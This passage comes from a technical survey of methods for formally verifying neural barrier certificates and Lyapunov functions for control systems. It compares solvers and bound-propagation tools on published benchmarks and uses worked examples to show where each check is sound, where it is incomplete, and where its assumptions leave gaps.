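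The proof fails if X is [−1.1, 1.1]. The line is now 1.21x, so c can be as large as 0.605 at x = 0.5, and the program finds dh/dt = −0.105 at a state where the real system does not violate the condition. Splitting the band at x = 0.55, which takes another binary variable, raises the lower bound on dh/dt to 0.349 and restores the proof. Using a band therefore keeps the check sound but makes it incomplete. Replacing x³ with a single line that fits it well would make the check unsound, because the proof would then be about a different system.

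The mixed-integer check that Zhao, Chen and colleagues published in 2022 also over-approximates, so it can't show that a barrier is false, as Ren and colleagues point out.

### A spacecraft in discrete time

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem in which almost everything is linear. One spacecraft has to dock with another in two dimensions. The state is two positions and two velocities, and the thrusters deliver up to one newton along each axis. The standard model of relative orbital motion is linear and has an exact formula for the state one time step later. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each steers the craft, and a second network, with two layers of 30, is the certificate.

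With the signs converted, the certificate h must be non-negative at the initial states and negative at the unsafe ones. From any state outside the docking area with h ≥ 0, it must also rise by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. Since h has an upper limit, it can't rise forever, so the craft eventually docks as well as staying safe. (Such thin margins matter once solver tolerances come in, which a later section covers.)

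The query about a single step contains the controller once and the certificate twice, for a total of 160 ReLU neurons. Mandal and colleagues ran it in Marabou, a solver for questions about neural networks, with the optimiser Gurobi as its back end.

Two parts of the problem are not linear. The first is the docking area, a disc one metre across. The check replaces it with a square of side 0.7 metres, whose diagonal is 0.99 metres, so a craft that reaches the square has also reached the disc. The second is the speed limit, which grows with distance from 0.2 metres per second at the target to about 0.22 at ten metres. Both speed and distance involve square roots, so the check uses linear constraints to approximate the limit in its description of the unsafe states. The proof carries over to the true limit as long as the approximation counts every state that breaks the limit as unsafe. If it also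 counts some safe states as unsafe, a controller can fail the check at one of them.

In two of five runs, a single certificate covered starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. None of the runs for 4 metres finished within 12 hours. Mandal and colleagues then chained certificates together, so that each new controller only has to reach the states that the previous certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away. This took about 5.7 hours including training, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. The guarantee applies only at the moments when the controller acts, not between them.

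### Finding the pieces of the boundary

Enumeration lists the regions explicitly. The diamond from the previous section, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, has four neurons and therefore 16 on-off patterns, but only four of these hold on a region with any area. Each of the four regions contains one edge of the diamond. Condition 3 needs to be checked only on the regions that meet the boundary h = 0, which are usually far fewer than the patterns. A 512-neuron network that Zhang and colleagues checked in 2023 had 258 such regions.

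This method covers the state space with small boxes. For each box, bound propagation (described in the next section) gives a guaranteed range for h. If the range contains zero, part of the boundary may lie in the box, and a second round of bounds finds the neurons that could be either on or off there. The method lists every on/off pattern of those neurons and uses a linear program to discard the patterns that no boundary state in the box produces. This covers the entire boundary, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and k undecided neurons in a box give 2ᵏ patterns to check.

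Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, search without using the boxes. They repeatedly halve a line from an initial state, where h is positive, to an unsafe state, where h is negative, until they find a region that meets the boundary. The search then follows the boundary by flipping one neuron at a time. For each flip, a linear program checks whether the neuron switches at some boundary state of the current region. If it does, the neighbouring region joins the queue. Single flips are enough even where two neurons switch together, as at the top of the diamond, where the search reaches the other side through a pattern that holds only on the line x₁ = 0.

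Ren and colleagues (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) also start from such a line and move from region to region, but they keep only the regions that contribute a full piece of boundary, because their theorem requires no others. To test a region, they collect every constraint that holds as an equality along its whole share of the boundary and compute the rank, which is the number of independent equalities. On the upper right edge of the diamond, the only such equality is h = 0. The rank is 1, so the piece has dimension 2 − 1 = 1 and they keep the region. The pattern that holds only on the line x₁ = 0 meets the top half of the boundary in a single point, where the rank is 2, so they discard that region.

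SEEV also reduces the number of regions during training by penalizing differences in on-off patterns between boundary samples in the same cluster. For a spacecraft barrier with four hidden layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the barrier still covered as much of the safe region.

### Checking the motion on each piece

The 2023 method leaves the input free, so in each region it has to rule out boundary states where every allowed input makes h fall. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear constraints has no solution exactly when certain multipliers exist, so an optimiser can search for such a state and its multipliers together. The method then checks the kinks where regions meet, with one check for each combination of regions that share a boundary state. Ren and colleagues count up to 2ʳ − 1 combinations where r regions meet.

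SEEV makes the same checks but tries faster tests first. If each input can vary independently between −1 and 1, the largest achievable dh/dt is w·f(x) plus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w·g(x), so SEEV doesn't need to search over inputs. If h rises in every adjoining region when the input is zero, zero is also a suitable input at the kink. In the published comparison, only the spacecraft barriers took measurable time to check at the kinks.

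Ren and colleagues need no combinations, but their method works only for a fixed controller. In each region they minimise w·f(x) over the boundary with NLopt, a general-purpose optimiser. If any value is negative, the set h ≥ 0 is not invariant. If NLopt finds no negative value and the dynamics are nonlinear, they accept the barrier only after dReal returns unsat for every region.

They check the other two conditions by verifying that the initial set and the unsafe set don't touch the boundary, then checking one state from each to see which side the set is on. This works because a connected set that never touches the boundary lies entirely on one side of it.

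A barrier can pass a check when the input is free and fail when a controller fixes the input. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a 32-neuron barrier for an aircraft avoiding a tree. It passed their check, but dReal rejected it for the controller used in training. At the state dReal returned, this controller makes h fall at a rate of 1.30, whereas with no steering h would rise slightly. Both results can be right, because the barrier may work in a filter that corrects the controller but doesn't certify the controller without the filter.

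### What enumeration costs

The table shows some of the published results. "32-32-32" means three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

| Method | Network | State variables | Boundary regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 512 | 2 | 258 | 34 |
| | 512-512 | 2 | 1,150 | 620 |
| | 64-64 | 3 | 6,545 | 11,749 |
| | 8-8-8 | 6 | 270 | 89 |
| | 32-32-32 | 6 | 207,405 | 13,906 |
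| SEEV, 2024 | 8-8-8-8 | 6 | 4,918 | 60 |
| | 16-16-16-16 | 8 | 3,984 | 22 |
| Ren and colleagues | 96-96 | 3 | 15,558 | 19,686 |
| | 12-12 | 6 | 7,728 | 31,113 |

The 2023 method is much faster than SMT solvers that receive the whole network at once. On the two-variable benchmark, dReal needed about a second with 32 neurons and ran for more than three hours with 64. Both dReal and Z3 ran for more than three hours on the 512-neuron barrier that the 2023 method checked in 34 seconds.

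The computation needed depends heavily on the size of the network as well as on the number of state variables, which Zhang and colleagues name as the main influence. In their spacecraft tests, which all had six state variables, going from 24 neurons to 96 raised the number of linear regions from 270 to 207,405.

Finding the regions takes most of the time. For the largest spacecraft barrier, enumeration took 12,108 of the 13,906 seconds. For Ren and colleagues' 12-12 network, it took all but 13 of the 31,113 seconds. That network turned out not to be a valid barrier, but the method took more than eight and a half hours to show this because it lists every region before checking any. Checking each region as it was found might have ended the run much earlier.

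The runs in the table used different networks and computers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Ren and colleagues ran the 2023 method on their own networks, and theirs was faster on all but one of the networks that both methods could finish. They did not run SEEV. Their method took roughly four seconds per region on the 12-12 network, while SEEV took about a hundredth of a second per region in its six-variable run, so it's far from clear that theirs, the newest of the three, is the fastest.

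### The missing global optimum

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee needs the lowest value of each nonlinear program, and when f is nonlinear there may be several low points. Take h = x₁, which two neurons can represent, and let

dx₁/dt = (x₂² − 1)² + 0.3x₂ − 0.1,

where x₂ stays constant and lies between −2 and 2. On the boundary x₁ = 0, this expression is also dh/dt. An optimiser that starts at x₂ = 2 and goes downhill stops near x₂ = 0.96, where the value is 0.194, and reports a positive minimum. But near x₂ = −1.04 the value is −0.405, and trajectories leave the set there.

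The theorem requires that no bad state exists, and a local optimiser's failure to find one does not prove this. Ren and colleagues are right to raise this objection, but how much it matters depends on the system.

In the two-variable benchmark, the dynamics are quadratic and each piece of boundary is a line segment, so w·f(x) is a quadratic function of one variable along each piece. Its minimum lies at an endpoint or at the turning point, so evaluating it at those three points would certify the result. The spacecraft's dynamics are linear, and its thrust enters in the same way at every state. If the thrust is unlimited, the checks inside regions need at most a linear program, for which any local minimum is global. The checks at the kinks still involve products of unknowns, so the gap remains there unless one of the simpler tests settles them.

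SEEV's theorem closes the gap by requiring dReal for the nonlinear programs. An unsat result from dReal is reliable, but a delta-sat result is inconclusive, so the check with dReal is sound but not complete. The published times are therefore proof times only if dReal solved the programs in those runs.

### What the later method confirmed

Ren and colleagues' 24 networks allow a direct comparison between their method and the 2023 method. Their method verified 17 of the networks and falsified the other 7. The table groups these verdicts by the 2023 method's outcome on the same networks.

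| Outcome of the 2023 method | Networks | Later verified | Later falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, if every optimum was global | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unknown | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Ran out of memory | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The later method overturned none of the five earlier acceptances. This offers limited reassurance because all five concern the same system with two state variables, where a local optimiser is unlikely to go wrong. The 2023 method also left nine valid barriers undecided, although its condition is necessary and sufficient in theory. Ren and colleagues attribute this to strict inequalities, which the condition needs to separate the inside of a region from its edges but which standard optimisers don't accept. Replacing "less than" with "at most" leaves the condition sufficient but no longer necessary.

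The barriers that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 were not among the 24. The later method can't handle a free input, so applying it to the aircraft and the spacecraft would first require choosing a fixed controller.

### A boundary in several parts

A search that moves along the boundary finds only the part of it connected to the starting point. Ren and colleagues' completeness theorem therefore assumes that the boundary is connected, which training doesn't guarantee. They correctly remark that a single connected part of the set h ≥ 0 is enough if it contains the initial states, excludes the unsafe ones and is invariant. But their checks don't establish that the search has found such a part.

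Suppose the set h ≥ 0 consists of two diamonds. The large one is centred at (0, 0) and reaches 1 unit along each axis, and the small one is centred at (4, 2) and reaches 0.5 units. The initial states lie within 0.2 of (0, 0), and the unsafe states are those with x₂ > 3. Every state moves straight up at speed 1, except near the small diamond, where the motion bends smoothly until it points to its centre.

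Now suppose the search draws its line from (0, 0) to the unsafe state (8, 4). At the midpoint, (4, 2), h is positive, so the halving continues between (4, 2) and (8, 4) and ends at the edge of the small diamond. The search lists the small diamond's four edges and stops. The motion points inwards on all four, and neither the initial set nor the unsafe set touches them. The function h is positive at (0, 0) and negative at (8, 4). Every check succeeds, yet the trajectory from (0, 0) leaves the large diamond after one time unit and enters the unsafe set after three.

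The remark therefore doesn't fix the assumption, but one more check would. This check follows a path from an initial state to an unsafe one and records each crossing of the listed boundary. If the first crossing goes from h > 0 to h < 0 and the number of crossings is odd, the listed boundary separates the initial and unsafe sets, and the motion can't cross it towards the unsafe side. In the example, the line crosses the small diamond twice, so the barrier fails this check.

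SEEV assumes that its search follows the part of the boundary that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. It argues that this loses no generality because the search can be repeated for each connected part of the initial and unsafe sets. In the example, both sets are already connected, so repeating the search doesn't help. The faster searches gain their speed by giving up some of the certainty of the 2023 method, which avoids this problem because its boxes cover the whole state space.

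### Rank tests and dReal

Ren and colleagues' list of regions also depends on floating-point arithmetic. Their rank test treats a constraint as an equality if its largest and smallest values on a piece of boundary agree to within a small numerical tolerance. If the boundary crosses a region over a very short distance, the test may count one equality too many and drop the region, leaving the motion on that piece unchecked. In two dimensions, where a connected boundary is often a single loop, two dropped pieces can also keep the search from reaching the boundary between them.

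For the three nonlinear systems, every acceptance also rests on dReal, which left none of the 24 networks undecided.

The six-variable system is an easy test of this step, however. Its equation is dx/dt = −(1 + |x|²)x, so every state heads straight for the origin. On a piece of boundary where h(x) = w·x + b = 0, we have w·x = −b, and therefore

w·f(x) = (1 + |x|²)·b.

The condition holds everywhere on the piece if b ≥ 0 and nowhere on it if b < 0. For the 20-neuron network, dReal took 725 seconds to check 7,087 regions, although checking the sign of b in each region would have been enough.

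## Checks by bound propagation

Bound propagation takes a box of states and computes a range that contains the network's output at every state in the box, without listing the network's regions. If the range for h on a box of unsafe states is [−0.8, −0.1], condition 2 holds on the whole box. The computed range is usually wider than the true one, so a box can stay undecided even when the condition holds on all of it.

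### Intervals and lines

The simplest version of bound propagation passes intervals through the network, one layer at a time. In the running example, the barrier is h(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, the first neuron's input lies in [−1, 2], so its output lies in [0, 2]. The second neuron's input lies in [−2, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Therefore h lies between 0.5 − 2 − 1 = −2.5 and 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5.

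The true minimum is −1.5. The interval bound is lower because it is computed as if both neurons reached their maximum at the same x, but one does so at x = 2 and the other at x = −1.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the dependence on x. They enclose each neuron between two straight lines in its input z. For z in [−1, 2], the lines are

- above: (2/3)(z + 1), which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, and
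- below: a·z, for any a between 0 and 1.

For the second neuron, z = −x lies in [−2, 1] and the upper line is (1/3)(z + 2). Since h subtracts both neurons, its lower bound uses both upper lines:

h(x) ≥ 0.5 − (2/3)(x + 1) − (1/3)(2 − x) = −5/6 − x/3.

A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner. Here that corner is x = 2, where the bound is −1.5, which is the exact answer.

The upper bound on h uses the lower lines, with slopes a and b, and equals 0.5 − (a − b)x. When a = b, the bound is 0.5, which is again exact, but when a = 1 and b = 0, it reaches 1.5 at x = −1. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so a program can search for good ones without risking soundness. In deeper networks, the same substitution runs backwards from the output. The sign of the weight that follows determines whether to use the upper or lower line, and the gaps between the lines accumulate.

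### Splitting boxes

If the range is inconclusive, the checker splits the box and repeats the check on each part, a method called branch and bound. In our example, we can split [−1, 2] at 0.5. On [0.5, 2] neither neuron's input changes sign, so both ReLUs are linear and even interval bounds are exact, from −1.5 to 0. On [−1, 0.5] the interval lower bound is −1, while the true minimum is −0.5. This one split raises the lower bound over the whole box from −2.5 to −1.5. For smooth functions, such as most equations of motion, halving a small box roughly halves the error of interval bounds and quarters that of linear ones.

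In exact arithmetic the method is sound, because the bounds at every step include all the values that can occur. But it may never finish. In the rotating system from the SMT section, dh/dt is zero everywhere, so any looseness in the lower bound makes that bound negative, and a checker can keep splitting the box forever. In practice, tools stop at a limit on time or splits and report the result as unknown.

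The best-known tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN. Alpha refers to the adjustable slopes a, and beta to the constraints that arise when the tool splits a neuron into its on and off cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's present form. It accepts any function built from supported elementary operations, so one query can contain the barrier, the controller and the dynamics. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics card, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

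The basic task in bound propagation is to prove that F(x) > 0 throughout a box. The rate condition on a barrier function h applies only where h ≥ 0, but one can still put it in this form by setting F to the larger of −h and dh/dt + αh. Then F > 0 means that each state in the box has either h < 0 or dh/dt + αh > 0.

"Verified" means that the tool proved the inequality the user typed, including any tolerances. In a code example, Li and colleagues ask the tool to prove that a Lyapunov function V satisfies V(next state) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶. This allows V to increase slightly near the resting point. If the state stays in the box, the inequality forces V down towards 10⁻⁵ or below, but not necessarily to zero. A similar tolerance on a barrier's boundary would be more serious, for reasons given in the discussion of exists-forall searches.

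### Bounding the derivative

Checking conditions 1 and 2 requires bounds only on h, but checking condition 3 requires bounds on dh/dt = ∇h·f, a product of two quantities that both vary over the box.

For a ReLU network, the gradient depends on the neurons' slopes. A neuron has slope 1 if its input stays positive, slope 0 if its input stays negative, and a slope in [0, 1] if its input can change sign. On the box [−0.1, 0.6] in the running example, both neurons can change sign, so the slope of h lies in [−1, 1]. The motion −x + x³ lies between −0.601 and 0.316, so the lower bound on their product is −0.601. Because this bound is negative and the box contains the boundary state 0.5, the check is inconclusive.

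The check succeeds once the interval is split at 0.25. On [−0.1, 0.25], h is at least 0.15, so no boundary state lies there. On [0.25, 0.6], the slope of h is exactly −1 and the state's rate of change lies between −0.585 and −0.034, so dh/dt is at least 0.034.

The range [0, 1] also handles kinks when the controller is fixed, though a free input needs more care. The range contains the slopes on both sides of a kink, so a box that passes the check passes for every region that meets there, and the four-step argument of the kink section applies.

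### One input for each box

Hu and colleagues check trained ReLU barriers for systems whose inputs lie in a box. They cover the boundary h = 0 with small boxes of states and, for each one, pick a single input from the corners of the input range. Then they

1. compute a constant lower and upper bound for each component of ∇h,
2. bound the motion under the chosen input by linear functions of the state, using a Taylor expansion with a bound on its error, and
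3. combine the two into a lower bound on dh/dt + αh.

The gradient bounds are constants and the motion bounds are linear, so the combined bound is piecewise linear. It can be written as a ReLU network, and ordinary bound propagation can find its minimum. An older approach first reduces the gradient and the motion to intervals, which discards information about how they vary together.

Their own example is a mass with position x₁ and speed x₂, pushed by a force u between −1 and 1. With the sign converted, the barrier is

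h = 0.05 − ReLU(√2·x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(√2·x₁ − x₂).

In the box with x₁ from −0.1 to 0 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1, the second component of the gradient can be anything from −1 to 1. Neither u = 1 nor u = −1 therefore works for the whole box, and the lower bound on dh/dt is −1.14. Splitting the box at x₂ = 0 raises the bound to −0.14 for the upper half with u = −1. Further halving reaches the box with x₁ from −0.025 to 0 and x₂ from 0.05 to 0.1, where the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. The gradient there is exactly (−√2, −1), and dh/dt is at least 0.86.

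That box passes, but this h is not a control barrier function. At x₁ ≈ 0.0177 and x₂ = 0.01, a boundary state outside the original box, both neurons are on and the gradient is (−2√2, 0), so the force has no effect on h there, and h falls. One such state invalidates the certificate. This matters when reading the published results, because the table gives the share of boundary boxes verified. It covers two training methods and three values of α, for networks with hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons.

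| System | State variables | Hu and colleagues | Interval-based branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 70–78% | 45–75% |
| Point robot | 4 | 39–40% | 32–39% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 34–48% | 29–35% |

These percentages measure how tight the bounds are, not the probability of safety, and no barrier in the table is proved. With 100 grid cells per axis instead of 20, the share for the car rose to 94–96% at α = 0.5. It reached 100% only when Hu and colleagues removed the limit on splitting, in a check of the car with regular training and α = 0.1 that took minutes at most.

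The car is an easy system to verify. Its inputs are its speed and its turning rate, each between −1 and 1, so it can stop. With both inputs at zero, dh/dt is zero at every state, so any function meets the boundary condition, trained or not. The full result for the car therefore gives a good deal of information about the checker but almost none about the barrier.

For other systems, even a score of 100% would leave gaps in the proof. The procedure finds boundary boxes by comparing the signs of h at their corners. This assumes that h only rises or only falls along each axis within a box. The barrier with the narrow spike between 0.201 and 0.209 breaks that assumption. Its h is positive at both 0.20 and 0.21, so the procedure would never check the box between them. Keeping every box whose computed range for h contains zero would close this gap with little extra computation. Hu and colleagues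 also assume that the set h ≥ 0 contains no unsafe states, and note that subtracting a constant from h can shrink the set. Doing so moves the boundary, so the constant has to be chosen before the boundary is checked.

The check covers kinks inside a box, because the single input must work for every slope in the range, including averages. It can miss a kink that runs exactly along the face between two boxes, because each box can pass with a different input. On the diamond, suppose that u may range from −6 to 6 and that two boxes below the top corner meet at x₁ = 0. The left box passes with u = 6 and the right box with u = −6, but the state still escapes through the top. A trained network is very unlikely to have a kink exactly along such a face.

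### Saving part of a failed barrier

A barrier function h that fails its check can still define an invariant set. For a closed-loop system in continuous time, if dh/dt > 0 wherever h equals some constant c, then the set h ≥ c is invariant, even if the condition fails at h = 0.

Take dx/dt = −x + x³ again, now on [−1.1, 1.1], with initial states |x| ≤ 0.3, unsafe states |x| ≥ 1.08 and h = 1.05 − |x|. At |x| = 1.05 the state moves outwards and dh/dt is −0.108, so h is not a barrier certificate. But at |x| = 0.8, where h = 0.25, dh/dt is 0.288. The set |x| ≤ 0.8 is invariant, contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones, so h − 0.25 is a valid certificate.

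A checker can look for such a level using bounds it has mostly computed already, by testing the boxes whose range for h contains c. It can also keep one connected piece of the set and discard another whose boundary fails the check, since a continuous trajectory can't jump between them. In a discrete-time system, where such jumps are possible, the piece it keeps needs its own proof. The checker can't keep the verified part of a single connected boundary and ignore the rest. The unverified boxes in the table are of no use unless they can be separated in one of these ways.

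### Lines for both factors

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) also bounds the gradient by linear functions of the state. This helps with smooth activations such as tanh, whose slope varies continuously. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer. The method multiplies them starting from the last layer and replaces each product with linear bounds.

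The replacement is the McCormick relaxation. Suppose p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀. Then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The upper limits p₁ and q₁ give a second bound of the same form. For example, let the gradient be p = x and the motion be q = x − 1 on the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 on the product, whose true minimum is −0.25. The two McCormick bounds, −x and x − 1, each fall to −1 somewhere in the box, but their average is −0.5 everywhere. Vertovec and colleagues weight the two bounds equally in all their experiments, although other weights can be better.

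The method bounds the dynamics by a Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error term and applies the same relaxation to ∇h·f. It then bounds the contribution of the best input, rather than fixing one input per region. Let v be the effect of an input u on dh/dt, so that u contributes v·u, and suppose that v lies between v₀ and v₁ while u can range from u₀ ≤ 0 to u₁ ≥ 0. The best input then contributes at least the larger of v₁·u₀ and v₀·u₁. Pairing v₀ with u₀ instead can overstate the contribution. For example, if v lies between −2 and −1 and u between −1 and 1, the guaranteed contribution is 1, but v₀·u₀ is 2. Four of the six benchmarks have no input, so their results don't depend on this step.

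The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), and the checker splits an undecided one along its longest edge. It covers the whole state box X, so it needs no separate search for the boundary. A region passes if h is negative throughout it, or if it contains no unsafe states and the inequality holds. The benchmarks have two to four state variables, and all six networks passed on 100% of X:

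| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Seconds | dReal on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 seconds |
| 64-64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 seconds |
| 64-64 | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
| 128-256-128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64-64-8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | no comparison |
| 64-64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | no comparison |

These are proofs over every state in X, unlike the shares reported by Hu and colleagues. All the networks use tanh, so they have no kinks. The method also works for ReLU, with the slope range [0, 1] and the same exception for a kink along a shared face.

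The inequality is dh/dt ≥ −h, checked where h ≥ 0. It implies that h(t) is at least h(0)·e⁻ᵗ, so if h starts positive, it can't reach zero while the trajectory remains in X, and no gradient condition is needed. But the check doesn't rule out trajectories leaving X. In one benchmark, an aircraft flies at speed 1 past an obstacle, with its heading limited to 90 degrees either side of the y-axis. Inside X, y therefore never decreases, and it can stop increasing only at a heading of exactly 90 degrees to one side, where x changes at speed 1. Every trajectory eventually leaves X, so no set inside X is invariant, although the paper's theorem says that the certified set is. The computation proves that the aircraft avoids the obstacle for as long as it stays in X, which is weaker than invariance but may be all an engineer wants here.

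The gradient bounds remain the weak point for larger networks with smooth activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* that existing bounds are too conservative to scale, and derive tighter ones from the analytical properties of functions such as tanh.

### Systems with noise

Random disturbances change what a barrier can promise. If the noise is Gaussian, it can push the state anywhere, so no certificate can rule out danger forever. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, instead bound the probability of staying safe for H steps. The next state is F(x) + v, where v is random noise. Converted to the present sign (h is 1 minus their barrier), the conditions are

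- h ≤ 1 at every state in X,
- h ≤ 0 at every unsafe state,
- h ≥ 1 − γ at every initial state, and
- from any safe state x, the expected value of h one step later is at least h(x) − β.

The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least 1 − γ − βH from every initial state. If each trajectory stops at the first unsafe state it reaches, the expected value of 1 − h starts at no more than γ and grows by at most β per step, so it ends at no more than γ + βH. Since 1 − h is never negative and is at least 1 at an unsafe state, its final expected value is at least the probability of having reached one.

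This probability is over the noise alone. Unlike the statistical bounds discussed earlier, it needs no confidence level, because the conditions hold at every state in the sets they apply to. To check the last condition, Mathiesen and colleagues divide both the states and the noise into boxes, bound h(F(x) + v) by linear functions on each pair of boxes, and average those functions over the noise, which they can do exactly for common distributions. The check uses no derivatives, so it works even though their ReLU networks have kinks.

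The neural barriers had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, with H = 10. The certified probabilities were 0.99997 for a linear system with two state variables, 0.992 for a polynomial system with two, and 0.870 for a car with three. The best polynomial barriers gave 0.99976 and 0.681 on the first two systems and no useful bound for the car. On the linear system, the polynomial search took minutes, compared with hours for the neural barrier.

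The certificate's 13% bound on the car's probability of entering the unsafe area is very cautious, since the true probability is zero. The car starts at (−0.95, 0), moves 0.1 per step, and becomes unsafe only when the absolute value of one of its coordinates exceeds 1.9. The noise affects only its heading, and its first step is along the second axis, so after ten steps its first coordinate is at least −1.85 and its second is at most 1.

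The method also sets the barrier to its best value outside X, so the certificate treats any state there as perfectly safe. But the paper's definition of safety requires the state to remain in the safe set, which lies inside X. The certificate therefore bounds the probability of entering the unsafe part of X before leaving X, and a trajectory that jumps over the unsafe part and out of X counts as a success.

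### Training until the loss is zero

In all the methods so far, training on samples comes with a separate final check. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* merges the two by computing the loss from guaranteed bounds on whole sets of states. With the signs converted, the loss adds up

- how far the lower bound of h on the initial states falls below zero,
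- how far the upper bound of h on the unsafe states rises above −ε, and
- for each of the sets covering the boundary, how far the lower bound of dh/dt falls below ε,

where ε is a small positive number. No term can be negative, so a total of zero means that all three conditions hold, with a strict inequality at the boundary. This loss would reject the barrier with the narrow spike, because the bound on the initial states has to include its lowest point.

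The sets are zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. Like linear bounds, zonotopes represent how quantities vary together. A zonotope's image under a linear layer can be computed exactly, and each nonlinear layer adds directions to cover the approximation error. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so each round of training encloses it again by splitting X and discarding the parts where h can't be zero.

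The paper tests its method on 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, running each ten times from random starting weights, and every run succeeded. It compares the results with those of FOSSIL, the SMT-based tool, and SynNBC, which trains a network and then checks it by sum-of-squares programming. The table gives mean times for five of the benchmarks, and success rates where they were below 100%.

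| Benchmark | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 6.3 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 25.6 s |
| Darboux (polynomial) | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) | failed |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | not supported |
| Ratschan (nonpolynomial) | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | not supported |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13. SynNBC solved five and was faster than set-based training on two of them. SynNBC supports only polynomial dynamics with a single initial set and a single unsafe set, which accounts for most of its failures.

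The perfect record is partly due to choosing the network for each problem. For a linear system with four state variables, a barrier that is a weighted sum of the variables always worked, while a network with eight hidden neurons succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the method split the state space. On the exponential benchmark, the weighted sum never worked. The networks in these comparisons have at most ten hidden neurons, so the nine-variable result is better evidence of how many dimensions the method can handle than of how large a network it can handle. It is still impressive that a check covering the whole boundary can run thousands of times within a few minutes of training.

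The underlying theorem assumes a differentiable barrier. With ReLU, the argument would still hold for these closed-loop systems if the enclosure of each neuron's slope included every value the slope can take at a kink. As elsewhere, the conditions cover only states in X.

The algorithm computes the loss, updates the weights, and only then tests whether the loss was zero. This is harmless with plain gradient descent, which the printed algorithm uses, because a zero loss has a zero gradient and the last update changes nothing. An optimiser with momentum would still move the weights, so the program would return a network slightly different from the one it had proved safe. Saving the weights before the update avoids this.

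## Changes to the problem before it is checked, and proofs in Lean

A sound checker proves the formula it is given, which may not be the formula the engineer needs. Researchers often simplify a problem so that a solver can finish. They restrict the check to a box, exclude a ball around the point where the system settles, replace a sine with a polynomial, or replace the whole system with a network fitted to data. The proof for the simplified problem can be correct even if the original system is unsafe.

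### A box that trajectories can leave

dReal and most bound-propagation tools need a finite range for every variable, so papers usually check the conditions inside a box X. As the first section noted, a trajectory can then leave X and come back at an unsafe state. In the following example, every trajectory from the initial set does this.

In the rotating system from the SMT section, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, states circle the origin clockwise. Here X contains the states with x between −2 and 2 and y between 0.1 and 2. The initial states have x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The unsafe states have x between −1.1 and −0.9 and the same range of y. The candidate barrier is h(x, y) = x.

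This h is positive at every initial state and negative at every unsafe one. On the boundary x = 0, dh/dt = y, which is at least 0.1 inside X. All three conditions hold strictly, so a perfect solver would return unsat. But a trajectory from (1, 0.5) leaves X through its bottom edge at time 0.37, passes below it, and reaches the unsafe state (−1, 0.5) at time 4.07.

This h violates the first section's requirement that the set h ≥ 0 lie in the interior of X, because h is positive along the right half of the bottom edge.

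### A ball around the resting point

A Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at a resting point, must decrease everywhere except at that point. dReal works poorly close to the resting point (see the SMT section), so tools exclude a small ball around it from the check.

For the system dx/dt = 0.0025x − x³ with V = x², dV/dt = 2x²(0.0025 − x²), which is negative wherever |x| > 0.05. A check that leaves out |x| < 0.1 therefore accepts V, although the resting point 0 is unstable. A state that starts at 0.001 drifts away from 0 and approaches 0.05. The check proves that trajectories end up within 0.1 of the resting point, which isn't stability but is good enough for many machines.

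This change rarely causes problems for barriers, because their derivative condition concerns only states where h = 0. In the running example, h = 0.5 − |x| is at least 0.4 throughout the region |x| ≤ 0.1, so condition 3 does not apply there. The sign conditions must still be checked in the region, since a narrow spike could lie inside it.

### Approximate equations of motion

Replacing the dynamics affects both barriers and Lyapunov functions. Z3 cannot handle sine, so a researcher may instead give it the Taylor polynomial x − x³/6, which is accurate near zero but badly wrong further out.

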